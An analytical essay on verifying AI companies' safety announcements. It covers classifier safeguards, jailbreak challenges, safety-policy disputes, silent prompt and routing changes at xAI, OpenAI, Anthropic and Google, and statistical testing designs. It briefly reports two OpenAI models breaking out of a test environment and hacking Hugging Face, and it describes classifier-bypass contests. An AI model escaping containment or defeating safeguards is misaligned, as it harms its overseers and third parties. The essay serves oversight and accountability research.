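Stein-Perlman found Google DeepMind's security claim entirely believable, but thought the level of security it described was too low for the danger. He found xAI's more ambitious claim very implausible. He thought some companies' safeguards against misuse looked adequate if they were switched on, but could not tell whether they were always on. These are one analyst's judgements based on public documents, and his views on security are partly guesswork.

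Anthropic disclosed the most checkable detail, so critics had more to dispute. A company that mentions only "filters" says so little that it can hardly be wrong. Counting only the disputed sentences in an announcement would therefore penalise the companies that disclose most. A fairer comparison also counts the details each company left out.

### Anthropic, May 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed it. The standard did not extend to Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, because that model had not come near the threshold. The main controls that Anthropic named were these:

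| Control | Was it new? | Could an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on requests and replies | Yes, for a model on general sale | Yes, when they block something |
| Monitoring of past traffic | Partly; the previous standard already included automated detection | No |
| Rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers | An extension of earlier programmes | Yes, for participants |
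| Outside firms that watch forums and black markets for such tricks | Unclear | No |
| Rapid repairs when someone finds a trick | Partly; the plan dates from 2024 | Indirectly, if a published trick soon stops working |
| Exemptions for vetted customers | Yes | Only to those customers |
| Limits on data leaving the systems that hold the weights | Yes, but "preliminary" | No |
| A second person's approval for access to the weights | Apparently not entirely | No |
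| A list of approved software for staff computers | Presented as new | No |
| Extra review of changes to sensitive code | Presented as new | No |

An outsider can't tell how much of the security was new, though an auditor with a dated list of controls could. Anthropic refers to "more than 100 different security controls" in the announcement and "more than 100 new controls" in the longer report, but its October 2024 plan had described many of the planned measures as already in place. Anthropic also lists the approval rule among its enhancements for ASL-3, then writes of its "continued use" of that rule. Perhaps only the software that enforces the rule was new.

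The announcement concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. A test at that stage with questions about nuclear weapons would therefore have revealed nothing about the classifiers.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company exempts some users with a legitimate business need from the classifiers that restrict its models' output. Its staff check that each organisation is genuine, follows Anthropic's rules and protects its information. Anthropic can switch the classifiers back on if it sees misuse, and it pays outside firms to look for leaked access keys from exempt organisations.

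Some of the evidence that the classifiers deployed with Opus 4 worked came from tests of an earlier version. In a public challenge, 339 people got past that version on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past it on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. The deployed classifiers were smaller and designed to produce fewer false refusals, and Anthropic warned that they might be easier to defeat. It had also tested near-final versions with its own teams and outside partners. The challenge results are still evidence about the method, but they belong in a separate row from the deployed control.

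Anthropic had also edited the standard shortly before activating it. A version of the policy that took effect on 14 May reduced the list of people ASL-3 security had to protect against. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Stein-Perlman objected that the exclusion probably covers many employees, and that an outside hacker could break in through any of them. He presumed that Anthropic had made the change because it could not meet the old standard. His explanation of the motive is a guess, but the timing is on record, and the edit changes what Anthropic is claiming when it says it meets the standard.

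The best-known dispute over the launch concerned ASL-4, the next level up. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". On launch day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs. The main page listing old versions of the policy did not highlight that the promise had been removed, though a marked-up copy linked from that page discussed it.

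The policy in force that day partly supports both sides. Anthropic had set thresholds above level 3, but for most of the matching protections it only planned to add information later. It had also replaced its 2023 promise with a new one, to describe the protections for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Anthropic was keeping the new promise, by its own assessment of Opus 4, but it had not kept the 2023 one, which would have required the work one level earlier. The next version of the policy, in February 2026, dropped fixed safety levels for future models, so the policy never included the promised details of ASL-4.

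### OpenAI, February 2026

OpenAI launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex with extra safeguards against hacking. In the introduction to the system card, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". To identify those safeguards, a reader has to consult OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has four requirements for a High model in this domain.

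| Requirement in the framework | What OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|
| Security controls at the High standard | Several layers of protection for the weights, in a passage that still names an older product, ChatGPT agent |
| Safeguards against misuse, for release to customers | Refusal training, a two-stage monitor for hacking requests, account penalties, and identity checks for frequent users of risky functions |
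| Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale use inside OpenAI | Monitoring after the fact; OpenAI held that the requirement did not apply |
| Contributions to defence against hacking | A free security tool for selected open-source projects, among other things |

Safeguards against misalignment protect the company from its own model, for example if the model deceives its developers or sabotages their research. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 of the card that its measures may not appear to meet the required standard.

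The card broadly supports this, but Gallagher's paraphrase combines two admissions. In the section on internal use, OpenAI says that its monitoring works only after the fact, so it does not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report". In a note at the end of the section, OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and accepts that readers could take it to require these safeguards for every High cybersecurity model used internally. OpenAI says it meant to require them only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and it does not concede that it broke the framework.

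The framework gives this reading some support. The risk column of its table says the danger of a model escaping OpenAI's control arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The next column lists the safeguards, which OpenAI labels as guidelines specific to those risks. A reader could infer that the safeguard is necessary only when the whole risk, including long-range autonomy, is present.

But the requirement itself contains no such condition. OpenAI also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any domain. If the cybersecurity requirement also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that entry. Ten months before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, had already said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger these safeguards. Nolan (2026), in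 *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The critics' reading fits the published text better, though not conclusively. OpenAI knows what it meant, but the public could rely only on what OpenAI had written, and the company published its clarification in the same document that announced the launch.

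Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that ability out. For autonomy it applied a looser test, saying only that it had no evidence of the ability yet. It conceded that it had no robust way to measure autonomy and had relied on substitute measures. In the same card, OpenAI described the model's hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". By contrast, the model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. OpenAI told Nolan that expert judgements inside the company had confirmed its conclusion, and it denied the Midas Project's allegation that it had broken California law.

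The misuse safeguards are easier to look for, but the card does not make clear what a tester should expect. In one passage, OpenAI describes a system that blocks both harmful requests and high-risk ones that could be used for attack or defence. In another, it says that logged-in users get the advanced hacking capabilities by default, subject to monitoring. OpenAI also sent some risky traffic to a less capable model. A tester whose request was not blocked could not have told whether the system had failed or was working as OpenAI intended.

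The argument about autonomy returned in July 2026, after two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models worked on their own for days. That would seem to satisfy OpenAI's own condition, and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August, so anyone judging a later launch should check which version applied.

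xAI had also narrowed a rule to exclude one of its models. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, Gallagher writes. She objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. xAI had published a number that anyone could compare with a test result, which is unusually checkable, but the explanation made the number irrelevant to this model. The "model" field of a claim list should therefore record which models a rule covers before the company releases the next one.

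### Anthropic, November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold in its scaling policy for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*) rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

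The two statements are compatible because there are two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic can find that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Expecting such progress is enough to meet the threshold, even if no existing model has produced it.

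This finding would have had larger consequences in 2025. Under the policy in force when Opus 4 was launched, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required, at minimum, security that could stop a foreign state from stealing its weights. Anthropic also expected to need a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. GovAI explains that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place.

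Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that pledge, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which Gallagher quotes. He said the old rules put the company under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting them could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. Gallagher takes the change as evidence that companies will weaken their own rules when the rules become inconvenient. The two accounts could both be true, and they suggest that Anthropic could more easily admit to crossing the threshold in its November statement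 because the admission no longer threatened a pause.

The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include security against the strongest plausible attackers and protection against malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Its own plan for this threshold has five parts:

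- complete ambitious research projects on security
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for problems
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for doing so
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert

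Most of these are continuing projects that Anthropic had set itself before November, and it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments. Meeting the threshold therefore doesn't trigger a new set of controls, whereas the launch of Opus 4 did. The determination that Zinner quotes gives a finding and the grounds for it, but doesn't identify any new control or the product and users it would apply to.

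Anthropic had reported progress on parts of the plan before the determination. It said it had launched the security research projects by April 2026, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal for finding weaknesses on 6 October, having built an automated system to attack its classifiers and compared the results with those of outside participants. The goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic describes used outsiders' attacks on the biological ones. On 19 October Anthropic moved the completed goal from the roadmap to an archive page, so a reader who saved only the current roadmap in November would have missed it.

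*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also covers voluntary actions by the company, under a heading that links them to his proposed principles for AI legislation. To attribute any of these actions to the threshold, a reader would need to know when the action began and whether Anthropic had already planned it. Customers are unlikely to notice most of the work under the threshold, because it concerns Anthropic's own research and security. The best place to look for a change is the first Risk Report after 10 November, which should give the status of each part of the plan.

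## How software safeguards can change without notice

A safety announcement that is accurate on launch day can be out of date a week later, because engineers keep changing the software on the company's servers.

Developers who buy access to a model can pin it by requesting a dated version, such as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", instead of a general name that the company may later attach to a newer model. Pinning is meant to keep the weights the same, but the instructions, classifiers and account rules around the model have their own versions, which customers usually can't choose or see.

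### Seven places where a company can make a change

| Where the change happens | What a user would see | Why pinning the model doesn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A new tone, new refusals or nothing at all | The company adds its instructions to the request separately from the model |
| Default setting | Perhaps a different option in a menu, which most people leave alone | The same model runs with different settings |
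| Classifier cut-off | Slightly more or fewer blocks | The classifier is a separate model |
| Routing rule | A change of speed or style, and sometimes a notice or another model's name in a log | The rule can divert a request before it reaches the pinned model |
| Account exemption | Nothing, unless it is the user's own account | The exemption belongs to the customer, not to the model |
| Staged rollout | A change that a colleague with the same product doesn't have yet | Two people can use the same model with different software around it |
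| Model behind a product name | Better, worse or different answers under the same name | Many apps offer only the product name, so there is nothing to pin |

One customer's settings can affect several of these at once. According to OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can suspend access to its strongest hacking models after enough suspicious traffic. It also blocks individual requests from customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, sometimes partway through a reply, as it does with GPT-5.4 Thinking. A customer who changed that data arrangement would get different safeguards on the same model. OpenAI also warns that the model behind a general name can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved.

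Exemptions are the hardest of these changes to see from outside. The vendor WaveSpeed describes Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 without the classifiers, available only to approved cybersecurity partners and a smaller group of biology researchers. If Anthropic approved a hundred more organisations, many more people could use the model without its classifiers, but Fable 5 would look the same to everyone else.

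Some safeguards also respond to what a user does. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Anthropic is also adding account trust signals to these safeguards. For two of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may run extra checks on every request from an account that has recently sent many risky ones. A user can therefore face stricter safeguards even when the company has changed nothing. A tester who sends hundreds of alarming prompts may tighten the account's safeguards while measuring them.

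### A worked example of a classifier cut-off

A classifier can score each request, for example from 0 for harmless to 1 for dangerous, and the service blocks every request that scores at or above a cut-off. Engineers can move the cut-off by editing one number. The invented figures below are for a service that receives 100,000 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones a day.

| Cut-off | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests that get through | False refusals | Share of blocks that are correct |
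|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 150 | 50 | 300 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 67% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 95% of the false refusals but lets through five times as many harmful requests. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would see a false refusal every hundred days, on average, instead of every five, and would probably think the product had improved. The company could truthfully report that its blocks had become much more accurate, since two thirds of the requests it blocked would now be harmful.

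If the classifier stays the same, reducing either false refusals or missed harmful requests increases the other. Only a better classifier can reduce both, so a drop in false refusals could mean that the classifier improved or that it now misses more harmful requests.

Anthropic updated the biology classifier for Fable 5, a model already on sale, and kept the model's name. It dates the update to 6 August 2026. The classifiers cover a large fraction of biology questions that could serve either good or bad ends, such as those on virology and drug design. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic defends its caution by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A biologist who was blocked less often after such an update could not tell whether Anthropic had built a better classifier, raised the cut-off for blocking or shortened the list of restricted subjects. Only someone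 who also sent requests that ought to be blocked could start to tell these explanations apart.

### OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

On 12 February 2026, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and posted a log entry in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The subscriber had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex, but the entry listed the answering model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11".

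OpenAI designed its service to reroute some requests as one of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model involved in the wording dispute over misalignment safeguards. According to *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI page for developers from early in the rollout, classifiers checked for signs of suspicious hacking activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect only a very small portion of traffic. Some checks applied to whole accounts, so a programmer could lose the newer model for unrelated work as well. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

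OpenAI had therefore disclosed the rule, but many users got no notice when it affected them. When the company wrote the page, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a message about rerouting, and it said the other versions would follow within days. By the end of April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described notices in both the command-line tool and the app.

Some of the rerouted users had done nothing suspicious. OpenAI accepted that it would occasionally flag legitimate work, or work unrelated to security, and Vaughan points to dozens of such cases on the tool's public GitHub page. According to a second-hand account from a commenter in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, an OpenAI bug had also flagged users by mistake, and the company had apparently fixed it. OpenAI let affected users regain access to the model by verifying their identity, but in a later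 *Ask HN* post, a user complained that the problem had come back even after verification.

The log entry is much better evidence than the slowdown that prompted it. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether launch-day demand was the cause, which it could easily have been. The log also has a weakness, because OpenAI's servers supply the model name it records. But this entry matched what OpenAI had published about the rule, so there is little reason to doubt it.

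### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, complained that Claude was getting worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. None of them changed a safeguard, but Anthropic made them in default settings, the software that manages a conversation, and the system prompt, and companies put safeguards in those layers too.

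- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long for replies that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it tried to save computing costs by deleting Claude's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
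- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that asked for shorter replies. This hurt the quality of Claude's coding, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Anthropic explained the first change in a message inside the product. But users had to wait until late April, about seven weeks after that change, for an account that linked all three changes to the decline they had noticed.

Pinning a model would not have revealed the problem. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so testing Opus 4.6 there would have shown nothing wrong. Each change also affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the combined result looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic could not at first distinguish it from the usual variation in feedback.

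Anthropic had difficulty finding the faults even with full access to its own systems. Its tests did not reproduce them at first, and two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to find. Anthropic had also tried the prompt line about shorter replies for several weeks without seeing any harm. When it later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, it found a 3% drop on one test. A style instruction might have a similarly small effect on refusals, which an outsider would need a large test to detect.

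### Grok's system prompt in 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. Changes to its instructions caused three public incidents in 2025, and xAI blamed individual employees for two of them.

In February, xAI admitted that someone had changed the system prompt to shield Musk and Donald Trump after Grok had named them as leading sources of misinformation. The company attributed the change to an employee who had come from OpenAI. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by the software developer Willison, quotes a post in which Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that the employee had made the change without asking anyone.

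Grok's answers remained softer after xAI removed the instruction, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In April tests, Grok also no longer repeated the criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using other controls, such as further training. That is plausible, but a change in answers does not show which control caused it.

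The second incident was much easier to notice, because users who asked about a photo of a dog or a baseball player's results got remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Early on 14 May, somebody had altered the prompt so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI called the change unauthorised and restored the previous prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to make its reviews stricter, have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

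In July, Grok began praising Hitler. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behaviour seemed to come from a new instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on 8 July. It later gave a different explanation, saying that a software update on the night of 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend the politically correct. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

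Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the sentence about offending people and didn't find it. Anyone checking the public copy less than two months after the company promised to publish its prompts would have missed the text that xAI itself blamed.

Asking a chatbot for its instructions does not reliably reveal them. Willison first reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, refused to reveal its prompt. He then added that a display fault might explain the apparent refusal, and that a prompt another user had extracted might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok's prompt.

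### Which model ran Google's Deep Think

In February 2026, Google wrongly told the Midas Project that its upgraded Deep Think mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, had not named a new underlying model. Gallagher reports that when the group asked again about safety tests, Google added that it had carried out "additional safety evaluations" and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

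Google's later publications contradict its first answer. A week after the upgrade, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* introduced the model of that name as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* gives the same headline scores under the new name and describes the mode as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google corrected its first statement. No public evidence establishes whether the spokesperson was misinformed or meant to mislead.

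According to Mowshowitz, the company still held that its safety framework did not strictly require new tests. But Gallagher notes that the framework calls for them when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The jump in Deep Think's reasoning score looks like such an increase.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) summarizes the company's results with the new model. Google had tested Deep Think specifically and found that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels. The model passed a lower alert threshold for hacking, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but it did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once Google allowed for computing costs. These findings are reassuring, and Google may well have had them at launch, but outsiders couldn't see them until a week later.

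The wrong answer also distorted the public argument. Mowshowitz believed that Google had only improved the software around an existing model, so he discussed whether users could have built something similar themselves. Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that critics were missing the point, because anyone willing to pay for more computing power could already exceed Deep Think's abilities. After the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mowshowitz thought the new model better explained the jump.

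### Deliberate changes, errors and insider acts

| Case | What changed | Kind of change | What outsiders noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Insider act, according to xAI | Softer answers about Musk and Trump |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Insider act, according to xAI | Replies that ignored the question |
| Grok, July 2025 | System prompt and the software that assembles it | A deliberate edit, then an error, according to xAI | Antisemitic posts |
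| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Routing | A deliberate rule that flagged some users in error | Another model's name in a log |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | The model behind the name | A deliberate upgrade, followed by a wrong statement | A jump in scores, then the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Default effort, stored reasoning and system prompt | Two deliberate changes and one bug | Forgetful or weaker work |

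A company can announce a deliberate change in advance, but not a bug it hasn't found, so protection against errors depends on testing and on records that let engineers trace a fault. A company also needs software that stops any one insider from changing a live setting alone. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but somebody bypassed it, which an auditor would call a failure of operating effectiveness.

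Outsiders can rarely confirm which kind of change took place. The explanations above come mostly from the companies, and a company may find it less embarrassing to blame a bug or a rogue employee than to admit that it chose to make the change. xAI's account of July 2025 at least included the times and the exact wording of the faulty instructions, which Willison could check.

Most of these cases came to light because the product became worse or stranger and people complained. None of them shows a company quietly loosening its protection against weapons or hacking. Loosening a classifier would give most customers fewer false refusals and no reason to object, so complaints are a poor way to detect the changes that matter most to safety. Regular measurement, including statistical change detection, is more likely to catch them.

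### What companies now promise to disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly promise to show users when a safeguard affects their own request. For GPT-5.6 models with extra checks, OpenAI displays a message while a check runs and may offer a retry on a less capable model. It promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", but that promise doesn't cover other routing rules. Developers using the API receive a specific error code when the hacking safeguards block them.

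Anthropic intends for users to see when its classifiers move a request from Fable 5 to an Opus model. After the complaints about Claude Code, it promised to test every change to that product's system prompt on each model and to make the changes easier to review and audit. Changes that might make the model less capable will go through a waiting period and a gradual rollout. Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

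These quality controls are sensible, but Anthropic did not promise to publish each change. Gradual rollouts also make outside tests harder to interpret, because two testers may be using different software on the same day.

Google has committed to less. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, it writes that it may update model cards "from time-to-time", which sets no deadline and would not require it to name a new model on the day it deploys one.

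None of these promises would require a company to tell the public promptly when it moves a cut-off or exempts another customer, although Anthropic might mention such a change months later in a Risk Report.

xAI made the broadest promise of the four in May 2025, when it said that the public would be able to review every change to Grok's prompts. On 23 September 2026 the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, the name the company now uses there, gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to those prompts. The company had updated several of its other projects that August and September. It is unlikely that xAI left Grok's instructions alone for ten months, so the public copy had probably fallen behind again. Willison had suggested a remedy in July 2025, which was to have the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

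## Testing a product before and after the announced change

In 2026 two groups tried to measure announced safeguards by sending prompts to a chatbot around the date of the change. In January, reporters at the news agency Reuters asked Grok for sexualised pictures of people who had not agreed to them, just after X announced restrictions on such images. From July to September, the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing group at the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for them. Only the institute had a baseline, a measurement from before the change, and OpenAI still disputes what its results mean.

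### Designing the test

Companies seldom give notice before an announcement, so a tester who wants a baseline needs to run the same set of prompts every few weeks. (Statistical monitoring runs prompts continuously.) The tester saves every reply in full, along with the date, app, country, account type, settings and any on-screen notice. If a new question comes up later, someone can score the old replies again.

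The tester then fixes the prompts and the scoring rule before seeing any results from the second round. The set needs both prompts that the safeguard should stop and harmless prompts close to the restricted subject. Without the harmless prompts, a company that blocks the whole subject would score as well as one with a precise classifier. The scoring rule needs separate labels for a refusal, a partial answer, an error message and no response, because a server fault and a safeguard can both leave the user with a blank screen. The tester does not show the company the prompts until both rounds are over.

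The tester then uses the list of claims to decide where to run the prompts. If an announcement covers an app, a website and an API, each in two countries, there are six combinations to test, because the safeguard may be missing from any of them.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal one day and an answer the next. Repeating each prompt helps to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose a product refuses a prompt in all three runs before the announcement and answers it in all three runs afterwards. If nothing had changed, three refusals and three answers would fall into that order by chance one time in 20. With five runs on each side, the figure is one in 252. Testers still need varied prompts, because ten prompts sent ten times each reveal little about the range of requests a safeguard can handle.

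The replies may also change because of something the company didn't announce, such as a new underlying model. To detect this, the tester sends the same prompts on the same days to a product that the announcement doesn't cover. Suppose refusals rise from 40% to 60% on the covered product, and from 42% to 57% on an older product from the same company. The increases are 20 and 15 points, so the announced safeguard probably accounts for only about 5 points. Economists call this calculation difference in differences. It assumes that refusals would have risen by the same amount on both products without the announced change, so the comparison product should be as similar as possible to the covered one.

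The tester records whether each account has the new feature yet and waits for any staged rollout to finish before running the main second round of tests. During the rollout, accounts without the feature make a good comparison group, because the tester can test them on the same product on the same day as accounts that have it.

### Grok's image restrictions

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates that Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still generated images for anyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*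 (2026).

X announced its main restrictions on 14 January. Its statement, which Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes, makes two claims that differ in scope:

- X had taken technical measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users.
- X would stop people from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear through the Grok account and "Grok in X", but only in places where such pictures are illegal.

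Neither claim mentions the separate app.

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not consented. They did not request full nudity or sex acts. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, which carries the Reuters findings, reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 prompts on 27 and 28 January. In 31 of the 45 cases in the first round, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable.

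Both rounds of testing in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) came after X announced its curbs, with the first beginning that same day, so the test has no baseline. Even a round on 13 January would have come after the subscription rule of 9 January. The estimate of 1.8 million images does describe the earlier period, but it counts public posts, which depend on how many people ask, so it isn't comparable with Reuters' success rates.

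The two rounds could still show whether Grok changed during January. The share of prompts that produced a sexualised image fell from 81.8% to 67.4%, or 14.4 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how much such a difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.818 × 0.182 / 55 + 0.674 × 0.326 / 43) ≈ 0.088

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 points, on either side of the estimate, so it runs from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 32. Grok may have become much stricter or not changed at all, and Reuters could not rule out randomness.

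To plan a better test, a researcher first chooses the smallest change worth detecting. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after, the number of prompts needed in each round is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a change when there was none.

| Change in the share | Possible example | Prompts per round |
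|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | A classifier stops covering many harmful requests | About 17 |
| 81.8% to 67.4% | The fall between Reuters' two rounds | About 140 |
| 82% to 77% | A modest tightening | About 1,020 |
| 2% to 1% | A new cut-off halves the false refusals | About 2,320 |

A few dozen prompts can reveal a switched-off safeguard, but the quiet adjustments that companies can make to a classifier take thousands.

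These figures assume that the replies are independent, which was probably untrue of Reuters' test. Each reporter sent about six prompts in the first round, some as follow-ups in the same conversation, and Grok may have responded similarly to requests from the same reporter. If replies to the same reporter have a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction multiplies the required number of prompts by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2. Reuters would then have needed about 280 prompts per round, and more reporters to send them.

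The result also depends on whether errors are counted as refusals. Grok failed to produce a sexualised image of the person in 24 cases across the two rounds, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, another copy of the Reuters report. In other cases it gave an error message, did not answer or drew somebody else. If five of the 14 failures in the second round had been ordinary server faults, excluding them would mean Grok produced the images in 29 of 38 cases, or 76%, and more than half of the apparent fall would disappear.

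Reuters had also asked the companies for comment five days before the second round. If xAI tightened any safeguards between the rounds, it may have been responding to the reporters. Neither X nor xAI answered questions about such changes.

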